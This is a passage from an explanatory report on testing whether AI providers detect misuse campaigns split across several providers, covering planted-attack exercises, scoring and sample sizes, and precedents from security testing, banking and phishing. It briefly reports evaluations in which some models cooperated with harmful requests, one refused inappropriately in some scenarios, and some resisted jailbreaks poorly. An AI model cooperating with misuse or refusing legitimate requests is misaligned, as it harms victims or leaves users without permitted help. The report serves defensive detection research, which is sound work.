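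The organisers keep a ledger of every step, with its time, provider, account, payment card and network address. They also record any work on a private model and mark the step at which a real attack would have begun to do harm. The ledger has to describe what actually happened, even where it differs from the script. If a model refuses a request, for example, the ledger should record the refusal. The script should specify in advance whether the operator then gives up or goes to another provider.

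Only the organisers can read the ledger until the exercise ends. Before the first campaign, they publish a digital fingerprint of the scripts, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. They also publish a fingerprint of each day's entries. The fingerprints prevent them from secretly removing a campaign that embarrassed a provider.

### Who knows about the exercise

A few people at each provider, such as a lawyer and a senior security manager, have to know about the exercise so that they can authorise the test accounts, which might otherwise break the provider's terms of service. The investigators and the engineers who maintain the detectors should not know which accounts are planted or when the campaigns will run. If a provider feels obliged to warn them, it can say that an exercise may take place sometime in the next year.

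The managers who know about the exercise also prevent it from having serious consequences. For example, if an investigator recognises the fake charity and is about to call the police, one of these managers asks the organisers whether the account is planted, stops the call and has the organisers record the time of the detection. Afterwards, each provider needs to remove the planted accounts from its lists of attackers, the indicators it has shared and any data it uses to train detectors.

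### Running each campaign whole and split

The organisers run each campaign in three conditions:

1. **Whole:** one provider receives every step.
2. **Split without sharing:** several providers each receive a fragment and can't exchange findings about it.
3. **Split with sharing:** the providers receive the same fragments but can send one another tips as they normally would.

To measure how much recall the providers lose when an attack is split, the exercise compares whole campaigns with split ones where the providers share no information. It also compares split campaigns with and without sharing to measure how much of that recall sharing restores. The exercise uses each provider's own detectors and investigators, unlike a test that divides up one company's old records.

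The whole campaigns should rotate among the providers. Suppose that providers A, B and C catch 60%, 40% and 20% of whole campaigns, and that 35% of split campaigns are caught by at least one provider. If every whole campaign ran at A, splitting would appear to reduce detection by 25 percentage points. Measured against the three providers' average of 40%, the reduction is only 5 points.

Preventing sharing is awkward when the investigators don't know which attackers are planted. The organisers can automatically compare outgoing tips with the ledger and hold back those about campaigns in the unshared condition. Tips about real attackers go through without delay.

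Investigators who caught a campaign once may also recognise it when it returns in another condition. Each run therefore needs different names, wording and accounts, and the organisers should randomise the order of the runs.

The organisers run matched harmless activity alongside each campaign. For the fake charity, three unconnected test customers could play the animal shelter, the school and the church, and make the same requests as the gang. Without them, a provider could score well by flagging everyone who wants a donation page.

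### Scoring against the ledger

At the end of the exercise, each provider hands over a dated copy of its detection record, and scorers who don't know the conditions compare it with the ledger. They need to score each level separately. The table shows invented results for 100 campaigns in each condition.

| Result | Whole | Split without sharing | Split with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter flags at least one request | 91% | 84% | 85% |
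| A provider bans at least one account | 70% | 52% | 58% |
| At least one provider recognises the campaign | 62% | 31% | 44% |
| Providers link at least two fragments | Does not apply | Not possible | 27% |
| A provider recognises the campaign before harm begins | 40% | 15% | 19% |
| Harmless test customers who set off an alarm | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Overall recall falls from 62% to 31% when the campaigns are split across providers, and sharing information between providers raises it to 44%. But sharing increases the proportion of campaigns recognized before harm begins by only 4 percentage points, so most of the extra detections come too late to prevent it. A provider that reported only flagged requests would show hardly any loss from splitting.

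Precision measured in an exercise is almost meaningless because the organisers choose how many attacks to plant. If a provider recognises 40% of 50 planted campaigns and wrongly flags 1% of 500 harmless test customers, its precision is 80%. At the same rates, its precision would be about 0.4% in the earlier example of a million accounts with 100 attackers. Real customers may set off fewer false alarms than the test customers, who were chosen to look like attackers, so the provider should also count false alarms in its ordinary traffic over the same period.

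Organisers should count false links between unrelated users separately. If each of three providers has 300 harmless test accounts, there are 3 × 300 × 300 = 270,000 pairs of accounts at different providers. A matching system that wrongly links one pair in 10,000 would create 27 false links. With a million accounts at each provider, there are 3 trillion pairs, and even an error rate of one in a billion would create 3,000 false links. An exercise with 900 harmless accounts is too small to measure an error rate that low, so the organisers should not promise that the same system would be safe on real traffic.

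Time to detection can mislead because some campaigns are never detected. If providers recognise 44 of 100 campaigns, and half of those within six days, the median for detected campaigns is six days, even though most campaigns are never detected. A better measure is the share of all campaigns recognised within fixed times of the first request, such as one day, one week and one month, along with the share recognised before the harmful step in the ledger.

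Detection times can also vary widely between organisations. Cyberbit (2026), a company that sells training exercises for security teams, analysed more than 1,600 live exercises and training cycles. The median time to detection was 62 minutes, but it ranged from 23 to 169 minutes across organisations and types of exercise. Teams took another 71 minutes to make their first response. A joint exercise should also record when a provider acts, because a fraudster who has been detected can keep working until somebody closes the account.

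### How many campaigns are needed

With 50 campaigns in a condition and recall near 40%, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.136

A measured recall of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so true recall could be from 26% to 54%. This is precise enough to distinguish a poor result from an excellent one, but not to rank providers with similar scores.

Comparing two conditions takes many more campaigns. To tell a recall of 40% from one of 50%, each condition needs:

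n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will find a real difference of this size four times out of five. Larger differences are much easier to find:

| Recall in the two conditions | Campaigns needed in each |
|---|---|
| 75% and 23% | 11 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
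| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 45% and 40% | 1,531 |

The top row uses the results of the 12-step example. The formula is unreliable for so few campaigns, so 20 would be safer than 11. A pilot with 50 campaigns in each condition would have an 80% chance of finding a difference of about 27 points. In the invented results above, with 100 campaigns in each condition, the 13-point gain from sharing has a margin of error of 13 points, so sharing might have made almost no difference.

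Running the same scripts in every condition can reduce the number of campaigns needed, because analysts can compare each script with itself. Suppose sharing turns 15% of campaigns from missed to caught, while another 5% go from caught to missed by chance. Recall rises by 10 points, and about 155 scripts would be enough to detect the rise, instead of 385 separate campaigns in each condition.

Writing new scripts helps much more than writing several versions of one script. If 385 campaigns consist of 77 scripts with five versions each, and the results for versions of the same script have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 128 independent campaigns. The margin of error at 40% recall rises from 5 percentage points to more than 8.

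To measure the false-alarm rate, the organisers need a separate sample of harmless test customers. If 10 of 1,000 set off an alarm, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the organisers would need about 3,000 such customers and no alarms.

Fifty campaigns is a realistic number for a laboratory test. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) describes a test of 14 security products against 50 multi-stage attacks. Running 385 campaigns in three conditions would take 1,155 runs, or about ten years of work for one person at two days per run. AI agents could play the attackers for much less money, but then all the attackers might write alike, and a detector could learn to recognise the agents.

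### What tabletop exercises test

In a tabletop exercise, people from different organisations talk through an imaginary incident. They find out who calls whom, who can authorise a ban, what the lawyers will let them share and which phone numbers are out of date. This helps them prepare for the shared condition of a live exercise, in which a tip that waits two weeks for legal approval may be worthless.

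In June 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran the first federal tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. An incomplete list of participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency, but not Anthropic or Google. CISA used the exercise to help prepare a playbook for cooperation, and planned a second exercise later that year for companies that build AI into critical infrastructure.

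The participants worked through an incident at an organisation with an AI-enabled system. They did not have to detect several customers using different AI models for the same attack. No tabletop exercise can measure recall, because the facilitator tells everyone that an incident has happened. The exercise therefore cannot show whether the providers would have missed the incident entirely, which is the most important failure.

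A live test can uncover that failure. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported on exercises in which CISA's hackers broke into two organisations and gained high-level control of both networks. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. The organisation that detected nothing could have done well in a tabletop discussion. Two organisations are too few for a useful recall figure, since one detection out of two has a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%.

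### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

As of 2026, there appears to be no published live exercise in which several AI providers tried to detect the same planted campaigns. The closest precedent for cooperation between competitors is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the joint exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and two of its own in simulated conversations, most of them run by an AI agent playing the user. It scored cooperation with misuse on roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more often than the researchers expected. OpenAI's o3 was more cautious, but it also refused inappropriately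 in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) ran different tests on the two Claude models. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two were about equal after OpenAI corrected the automatic grader's mistakes. A joint exercise can avoid some of these mistakes by comparing detections with a ledger, but people would still have to judge whether an investigator's notes show real understanding of an attack.

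These results don't measure detection by either provider. To run the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, which are the safeguards a joint exercise needs to test. The tests also didn't include attacks split between providers. But the companies agreed on access, exchanged findings before publication and published them, including unflattering ones, on the same day, which suggests that competition alone would not prevent a joint exercise.

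OpenAI also warns in its report that its staff developed some of the difficult conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models and then replayed them to Claude, which may have different weaknesses. If the organisers of a joint exercise refine their scripts against provider A, they will make A look worse than B, because the scripts will be fitted to A's weaknesses.

### MITRE's tests of security products

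MITRE has more experience with planted attacks. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, it imitates known attackers on a test network and records which of their steps each security product reports. In the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. Eleven companies took part. For the first time, the imitation attacks included cloud services and the attackers' early reconnaissance.

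MITRE does not rank the companies, so they calculate their own scores. CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. The result is impressive for those scenarios, but many of the steps belonged to the same two attackers, so detecting several steps does not mean detecting several independent attackers. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German guide to reading these results, describes how a single step could produce several detections in the 2021 round. Dividing detections by steps could therefore give a score above 100%.

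These tests did not always include false alarms. MITRE Engenuity, the foundation that then ran them, introduced background noise in the 2024 round. William Booth, general manager of MITRE's evaluations, told CyberScoop that some products in that round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. A table showing only detections would have made those products look much better than they were.

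In one of the 2025 tests, all the activity was harmless. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that three products still blocked some of it. MITRE also dropped a test about changes to trusted login systems because legitimate administration was difficult to tell from an attack. That was a reasonable choice for a test of security products, but a joint exercise can't avoid such cases. Dropping every campaign whose fragments looked legitimate would remove the split campaigns that providers are most likely to miss.

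Some products in the 2025 round raised hundreds of alarms, while others combined the evidence into a few. Forrester points out that the products with fewer alarms did not necessarily notice less. Scorers in a joint exercise should therefore count the campaigns that each provider recognised and, separately, the alarms its investigators had to read.

### DARPA's tests and McHugh's critique

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for large tests of intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a network that imitated a government site with hundreds of users, planted attacks in its traffic and gave the recordings to research groups. The 1998 test contained more than 300 attacks of 38 types. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of attacks whose types had appeared in the training data, but missed roughly half of the attacks of new types.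 The 1999 test contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and no system detected any attack from ten of those types.

The researchers knew exactly which traffic was an attack, but in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh argued that the rest of the test was much weaker. The laboratory had not shown that its artificial traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic, which is full of odd and broken data. The mix of attacks also did not reflect how often each kind occurred in practice, so an average over all of them had no clear meaning.

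Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan later compared the 1999 recordings with traffic from a real university server. They found that a detector could catch some attacks from quirks of the simulation. For instance, one number in each data packet's header took certain values only in attack traffic. Planted campaigns could have the same flaw if all the test accounts used prepaid cards from one bank or opened in the same week.

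Running the exercise on live services solves part of McHugh's problem because the background traffic is real. The attack mix remains a problem, because overall recall depends on how many planted campaigns are split evenly across providers and how many keep most of their work with one provider. The organisers should publish recall for each kind of split, so that anyone with better evidence about real attackers can recalculate the average.

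### Leaks and detectors tuned to the test

MITRE names the attacker months in advance, and companies adjust their products for that scenario. They can also change settings during the test, although MITRE marks detections that depend on such changes. In 2024, each company had a day to change configurations and repeat tests, according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. IT-Administrator calls this an open-book test and quotes a marketing employee at a security company who describes a "MITRE Mode" with settings nobody would use in practice. Such a test is good for learning whether a company can make its product detect a known method. A joint exercise is meant to test whether providers detect attackers without such help, so they should not know the attack scripts and should freeze their settings, or at least log every change.

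A leak can distort measured recall more than bad luck can. Suppose that true recall is 40%, but someone reveals 10 of the 50 campaigns to a provider's investigators. They catch all 10, and the providers catch 16 of the other 40. Measured recall is 26 out of 50, or 52%.

The organisers can check for leaks by planting some campaigns that nobody should be able to recognise. In these campaigns, unlinked accounts send only harmless-looking requests, and matched groups of strangers send the same requests, as in the two-worlds argument. If the providers flag 10 of 40 such campaigns but only 2 of 40 matched groups, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Either somebody leaked which accounts were the attackers', or the organisers gave those accounts some quirk that the strangers' accounts lack.

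Tuning can also inflate the results of a later exercise. Suppose recall was 40% in the first exercise, and a year later the organisers reuse 20 of its 50 scripts and add 30 new ones. The providers have studied the 20 old scripts and catch 90% of them, but still catch only 40% of the new ones. Overall recall is now 60%, although the providers are no better at detecting an unfamiliar campaign. The organisers should report recall on old and new scripts separately and keep some unused scripts for the next exercise. Comparing rounds with different rules is even riskier. IT-Administrator warns against comparing MITRE's results from 2021 and 2025, because MITRE has changed its measures and its test environment.

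Real attackers may also read the results. If the organisers publish that providers recognise only 5% of one kind of split campaign, some attackers will switch to that kind, and recall in real traffic will fall even though no detector has become worse. The organisers can reduce this risk by giving providers the details first, then publishing the totals, margins of error and false-alarm rates after providers have had time to improve their detectors. They will have to withhold some of the breakdown by type of split, which makes it harder for outsiders to correct for an unrealistic mix of attacks in the exercise.

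### Finding an organiser

An exercise that measures failure needs companies willing to take part. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of companies in MITRE's main evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that his team may have made that year's test too hard. If weak companies are more likely to stay away, the average recall of those that take part will overstate the average for all companies.

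Some security companies, including Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, have joined PIVOT, a newer British test. Its organiser, SE Labs, began imitating criminal and state-sponsored attackers in July 2026 and expects to publish results in January 2027. SE Labs plans to distinguish between detecting an attack, interrupting it before serious harm, and detecting it but letting the attacker go further. Analysts from two outside firms, Gartner and Forrester, will be able to examine the evidence before publication. A joint exercise for AI providers could copy both these distinctions and the outside review.

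A new industry body might eventually organise a joint exercise. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its proposed name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists support for outside testing, rules for reporting incidents and accreditation of auditors among the body's intended functions. Accredited auditors could write the scripts and hold the ledger. However, the planned tests concern the safety of models before release, and the working group had not decided whether the body would run any tests itself.

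## What other industries found when they pooled detection data

No AI provider appears to have published a measurement of how many more attackers it catches by pooling data with other providers. Banks and security companies have faced the same problem for longer. Money launderers use accounts at several banks, and phishing gangs attack many companies' customers at once. Some results from those industries suggest that AI providers would also gain from pooling, but the size of the gain depends on conditions that may not hold for AI providers.

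### Money laundering in simulated payments

Launderers pass money through chains of accounts at different banks, so each bank sees only a few payments that may look ordinary. In Project Aurora, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tested whether a wider view would expose these chains. Its researchers generated artificial payments and hid laundering patterns among them. *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that the data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers compared the view from each institution alone, from all the institutions in one country, and from institutions across borders (BIS, 2023).

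BIS's *Project Aurora* found that machine learning on data pooled across banks detected up to three times more money laundering than the current approach, in which banks work separately and rely on fixed rules. It also reduced false positives by up to 80%. Both figures combine the effect of pooling with the effect of machine learning. Suppose that fixed rules at separate banks caught 20% of laundering, machine learning at separate banks caught 40%, and machine learning on pooled data caught 60%. Detection would have tripled, but pooling would account for only half of the increase.

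*Project Hertha*, a later BIS project with the Bank of England, isolates the effect of a wider view much better. It describes a simulation with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks, 308 million payments and 2,000 laundering schemes. The banks knew a lot about their own customers. The operator of the payment system could see payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each account. In the main comparison, the researchers used the same type of machine-learning model for every view and let each model flag 1% of accounts.

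| Who looked for illicit accounts | Recall, all schemes | Recall, familiar patterns | Recall, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 44% | 52% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 48% | 31% |
| Banks with the payment system's risk scores | 49% | 57% | 41% |

Overall recall rose by 5 percentage points, much less than a reader might expect from Aurora's headline figure. The banks received only risk scores, not each other's customer records, so full pooling might have achieved more. The payment system helped most with schemes that used many accounts at many banks, and for some of these it doubled detection accuracy. It was much less useful for schemes that involved few accounts or mixed electronic payments with cash. Work on a private AI model poses the same problem as cash, because it leaves no record for AI providers to pool.

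The biggest obstacle to applying these results to AI is linking related requests across providers. A bank transfer identifies the sending and receiving accounts, so the payment system can follow the money from one bank to the next. When the fake charity orders its donation page from provider B and its pictures from provider C, neither request refers to the other. The banking projects therefore measured the value of pooling records that already contained many of the links. A fair simulation for AI providers would have to remove those links and make the detectors find them.

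Hertha's models also had better training data than AI providers are likely to have. A model that learned from labelled examples found 39% of illicit accounts in the payment system's data, while one that only looked for unusual activity found 6%. The labels were perfect because the researchers had created the criminal accounts themselves. A provider that had never recognised a split campaign would have no such examples to train on.

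Criminals were also common in the simulation, at 1% of accounts, so a method that flagged 1% of accounts and found 44% of the criminals was right in roughly 44% of its alarms. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 0.8% of alarms would be correct in the earlier example of a million AI accounts with 100 attackers, or 0.9% with the payment system's help.

BIS modelled the laundering schemes on published reports and expert advice. If real launderers behave differently, the true gain could be larger or smaller, and simulating more accounts would not correct the error. Aurora's next phase is meant to address this with real-world tests that could grow into a pilot. In a July 2025 update, BIS announced a workshop for that October and asked for case studies of pooled analysis, but gave no detection results from real payments.

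### Phishing sites that one company missed

Banks hire take-down companies to find fake copies of their websites and get them removed. In 2008 many of these companies kept their lists of fake sites to themselves, partly because they sold the lists. If company A discovered a site that impersonated one of company B's clients, B might never hear of it. *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) measured the damage by collecting lists from several sources and checking how long each site stayed online.

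Moore had published an earlier version of the analysis in his doctoral thesis, *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks* (2008). He used lists from two take-down companies and a volunteer project for the last three months of 2007. For each company, he asked what share of the sites attacking its clients appeared on its list, and whether another source had found them sooner. He did this rather than compare whole lists because each company cared most about sites that attacked its own clients.

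| Fake sites attacking the company's clients | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total from all sources | 7,106 | 2,178 |
| Company found it first or alone | 37% | 91% |
| Company found it after another source | 31% | 4% |
| Company never found it | 31% | 5% |
| Average time online if only the company found it | 13 hours | 16 hours |
| Average time online if the company never found it | 112 hours | 43 hours |

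Company A knew of 69% of the sites at some point. Its true recall was probably lower, because the total leaves out sites that no source found. The equivalent upper limit for Company B was 95%.

The companies' clients explain part of the gap. A worked for several large national banks, while B had many small banks and credit unions. Both companies missed a larger share of the fake sites when a bank was attacked more heavily. Moore suggests that a small bank can often find and report all of its few fake sites itself. An AI provider's recall could likewise depend on which attackers its models attract as well as on how good its detectors are.

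Clayton and Moore (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"?*, then estimated how sharing would have changed the total time that fake sites stayed online over six months. They expected it to fall from about 1,005,000 hours to 418,000 (58%) for A's clients, and from 78,000 hours to 61,000 (22%) for B's. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (2008), a blog post announcing the published paper, puts the extra time online at about five days when the responsible company never learned of a site and two days when it learned late. It also estimates that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk, but it calls the model behind this figure "rough and ready", so the time estimates are better evidence than the dollar figure.

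These are projections, because the companies had not shared their lists. They assume that A would have removed the sites it missed about as quickly as the ones it knew about, but some of those sites may have stayed online because their hosts were unresponsive. A and B also had a commercial reason not to share, since, as Moore points out, a company with a better list could lose its advantage. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, he tried without success to persuade take-down companies to share as antivirus companies do. An AI provider with unusually good detection could be reluctant to share for the same reason.

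One criminal group's phishing domains provide evidence that removal depends on companies acting on what they know. The "rock-phish" gang impersonated up to 25 banks on each of its domains. A and B tracked the gang continuously but began removing its domains only when it attacked their own clients. Domains that appeared on days when it attacked neither company's clients lasted 141 hours on average, compared with between 41 and 48 hours for those that appeared on other days. Many of the days without attacks on either company's clients were in December, when holidays may also have slowed removals, but the difference is large. A tip to an AI provider would probably do little good if the provider didn't investigate it.

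The same gang's domains show how easily a comparison of pooled lists can mislead. Domains that A, B and other sources had all found lasted 125 hours on average, compared with 15 to 40 hours for those on only one list. Companies have more time to find a domain that survives for weeks than one that disappears in an hour, so long-lived domains tend to appear on more lists. The difference therefore does not mean that wider knowledge kept domains online. Among AI providers, long campaigns would similarly be more likely to appear on several lists, so linked campaigns could seem harder to stop even if sharing had helped.

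The phishing results suggest that companies in the same business will miss many cases that others have found. They are a weaker guide to how much AI providers would gain by sharing. A fake website is public, so a company that receives its address can open the page and see the whole fraud. An AI provider that receives a tip must first find an account belonging to the same attacker, and may then see only a request for pictures of volunteers. The phishing results apply best to an attacker who gives several providers the same task. If the attacker uses different providers for different stages of a campaign, sharing will probably help less unless the providers also exchange what they know about the attack.

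### Why threat feeds hardly overlap

Many security companies sell or publish threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators such as network addresses and malicious files. Customers use them to recognise attackers that others have already seen. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, proposed six measures for comparing feeds:

- **Volume** is the number of indicators in a feed.
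- **Differential contribution** is the share of one feed's indicators that are missing from another particular feed.
- **Exclusive contribution** is the share that appear in no other feed in the comparison.
- **Latency** is the delay between an indicator's first appearance in any feed and its appearance in this one.
- **Accuracy** is the share of a feed's indicators that belong there, which corresponds to precision.
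- **Coverage** is the share of the indicators a feed should contain that it does contain, which corresponds to recall.

Anyone with copies of the feeds can calculate the first four. Accuracy and coverage require ground truth, and Li and colleagues knew of no way to establish it for all the addresses. They could still find some clear mistakes. Of the 47 feeds of network addresses they studied, 33 contained addresses that nobody could have reached over the internet in the week before they were listed, although some feeds may include these on purpose. They also found addresses of popular websites in 21 feeds. A company that pooled all the feeds and blocked everything on them would disrupt some of its staff's ordinary work.

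Most indicators appeared in only one feed. The share was 73% for addresses that scanned the internet for weaknesses, 88% for those that tried to guess passwords, and over 97% in the other four categories, which included spam and malicious software. Where feeds did overlap, one may have copied the other, which would inflate the overlap just as tips between AI providers can. Li and colleagues could not rule this out in one case, where 93% of a small feed also appeared in a much larger one.

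Expensive feeds overlap very little too. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared two leading services in *A different cup of TI?*, with access gained through a researcher's internship at a customer of both. Subscriptions in this market cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 attacker groups that both services claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators appeared in both, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for its network addresses. When both services listed an indicator, one listed it more than a month after the other on average, though that estimate comes from just 44 indicators.

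The choice of denominator matters here too. In the last five months of 2018, those 44 shared indicators made up 13% of one service's list but 1.3% of the other's, which was about ten times as long. Both figures are correct, so either company could advertise whichever made its service look better.

Low overlap can mean that both services miss most threats, or that they are watching different targets. Suppose that each service lists 1,000 addresses and 30 are on both lists. If both were searching independently for the same attackers' addresses, the capture-recapture formula would give:

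1,000 × 1,000 / 30 = about 33,300 addresses

Each service would have found 3% of the attacking addresses, and together they would have found about 6%. But the services may protect different customers. If 1,000 addresses attacked the first service's customers, 1,000 attacked the second's, and 30 of these attacked both, then each service has found every address it could have seen. The two lists are the same in both cases, but each service's recall is 3% in the first case and 100% in the second.

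Pooling gives every customer a more useful list when both services face the same attackers and each misses most of them. The additional addresses are less useful when the two services' customers face different attackers, because they help only if those attackers later move on to the other service's customers.

Bouwman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by comparing indicators for the same groups of attackers, but could not remove it. A spy group may use a different address for each victim, and the two services may have seen different victims. To decide between the explanations, someone would have to check whether the addresses on one service's list had also contacted the other's customers. A lookback search likewise distinguishes attackers who were present but missed from attackers who were absent.

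The overlap also depends on whether attackers or their indicators are compared. Both services knew of all 22 groups, even though they shared hardly any of the groups' indicators. The earlier capture-recapture study of phishing had a similar problem. If two AI providers caught the same 20 attackers, but each attacker had registered with a different email address at each provider, the overlap would be 100% for attackers and zero for email addresses.

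Customers may not push the sellers of feeds to improve recall. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services, and many valued a short, carefully chosen list because it saved their analysts' time. They were much less concerned about poor coverage. Investigators at AI providers could reasonably have the same preference for tips, which would skew the tips towards attackers who are easy to identify.

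### Signals and actions in child protection

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against child sexual abuse online, launched a programme called Lantern in 2023. Offenders often contact a child on one service and then move the conversation to another. Lantern's members therefore share signals, such as email addresses and usernames, from accounts that have broken their child-safety rules. Because a signal is a lead rather than proof, the company that receives it searches its own service and decides under its own rules whether to act.

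Lantern is close to the arrangement AI providers would need, because its members hold different parts of the same offender's activity. Its transparency reports count the signals members share and the actions they take. The signal count measures how much members share, and one member could raise it greatly by adding an old archive. Actions, such as closing accounts, are better evidence that sharing is useful, but they do not measure recall.

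Suppose a company receives 1,000 signals in a year, matches them to 300 accounts and closes 200 of those accounts. Sharing led to at most 50 new detections if the company had already flagged 150 of the 200 itself, but may have led to all 200 if it had flagged none. A dated copy of the company's detection record, as in a lookback test, would show how many it had already flagged. The count would still leave out offenders whom no member had noticed.

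### Which results support an expectation of gain

| Evidence | Source of truth | What it supports | Main difficulty for AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Simulated launderers | A gain from pooled data and better methods together | The effect of pooling is mixed with the effect of machine learning |
| Hertha | Simulated launderers | A modest gain from a wider view, larger for new patterns | Payments already link accounts at different banks |
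| Phishing lists | Sites found by any source | Firms miss many cases that others know about | A fake site is visible in full, and the total is incomplete |
| Threat feeds | None for most indicators | Lists differ greatly | Low overlap has several explanations |
| Lantern | Members' own reviews | Companies exchange signals and act on them | New detections and missed offenders are unknown |

Hertha and Moore and Clayton's phishing study provide the strongest support for pooling, and they have different weaknesses. Hertha's researchers knew every offender but had to assume how offenders behave. DARPA's artificial network traffic has the same problem, and MITRE's planted attacks also depend on a script. Moore and Clayton observed real criminals but could count only the sites that somebody had found. Since both studies found that a single firm's view was incomplete, the finding is unlikely to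 come only from the simulation or only from the choice of lists.

They do not give a common number that AI providers could adopt. Hertha's increase of 5 percentage points is the extra recall at a fixed number of alarms. Company A missed 31% of known sites, and its recall on the known sites would have risen by that much only if it had received and confirmed every site it missed. Neither figure measures how often an AI provider could link two fragments of a campaign.

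The phishing study would be the easier one for AI providers to copy. Each provider would give a neutral researcher a dated list of the attackers it had identified. The researcher would arrange lookback searches for attackers on the other lists, then report how many each provider had found first, found late or missed. Take-down companies accepted a similar arrangement in 2007, giving their lists to Moore and Clayton but refusing to give them to each other.
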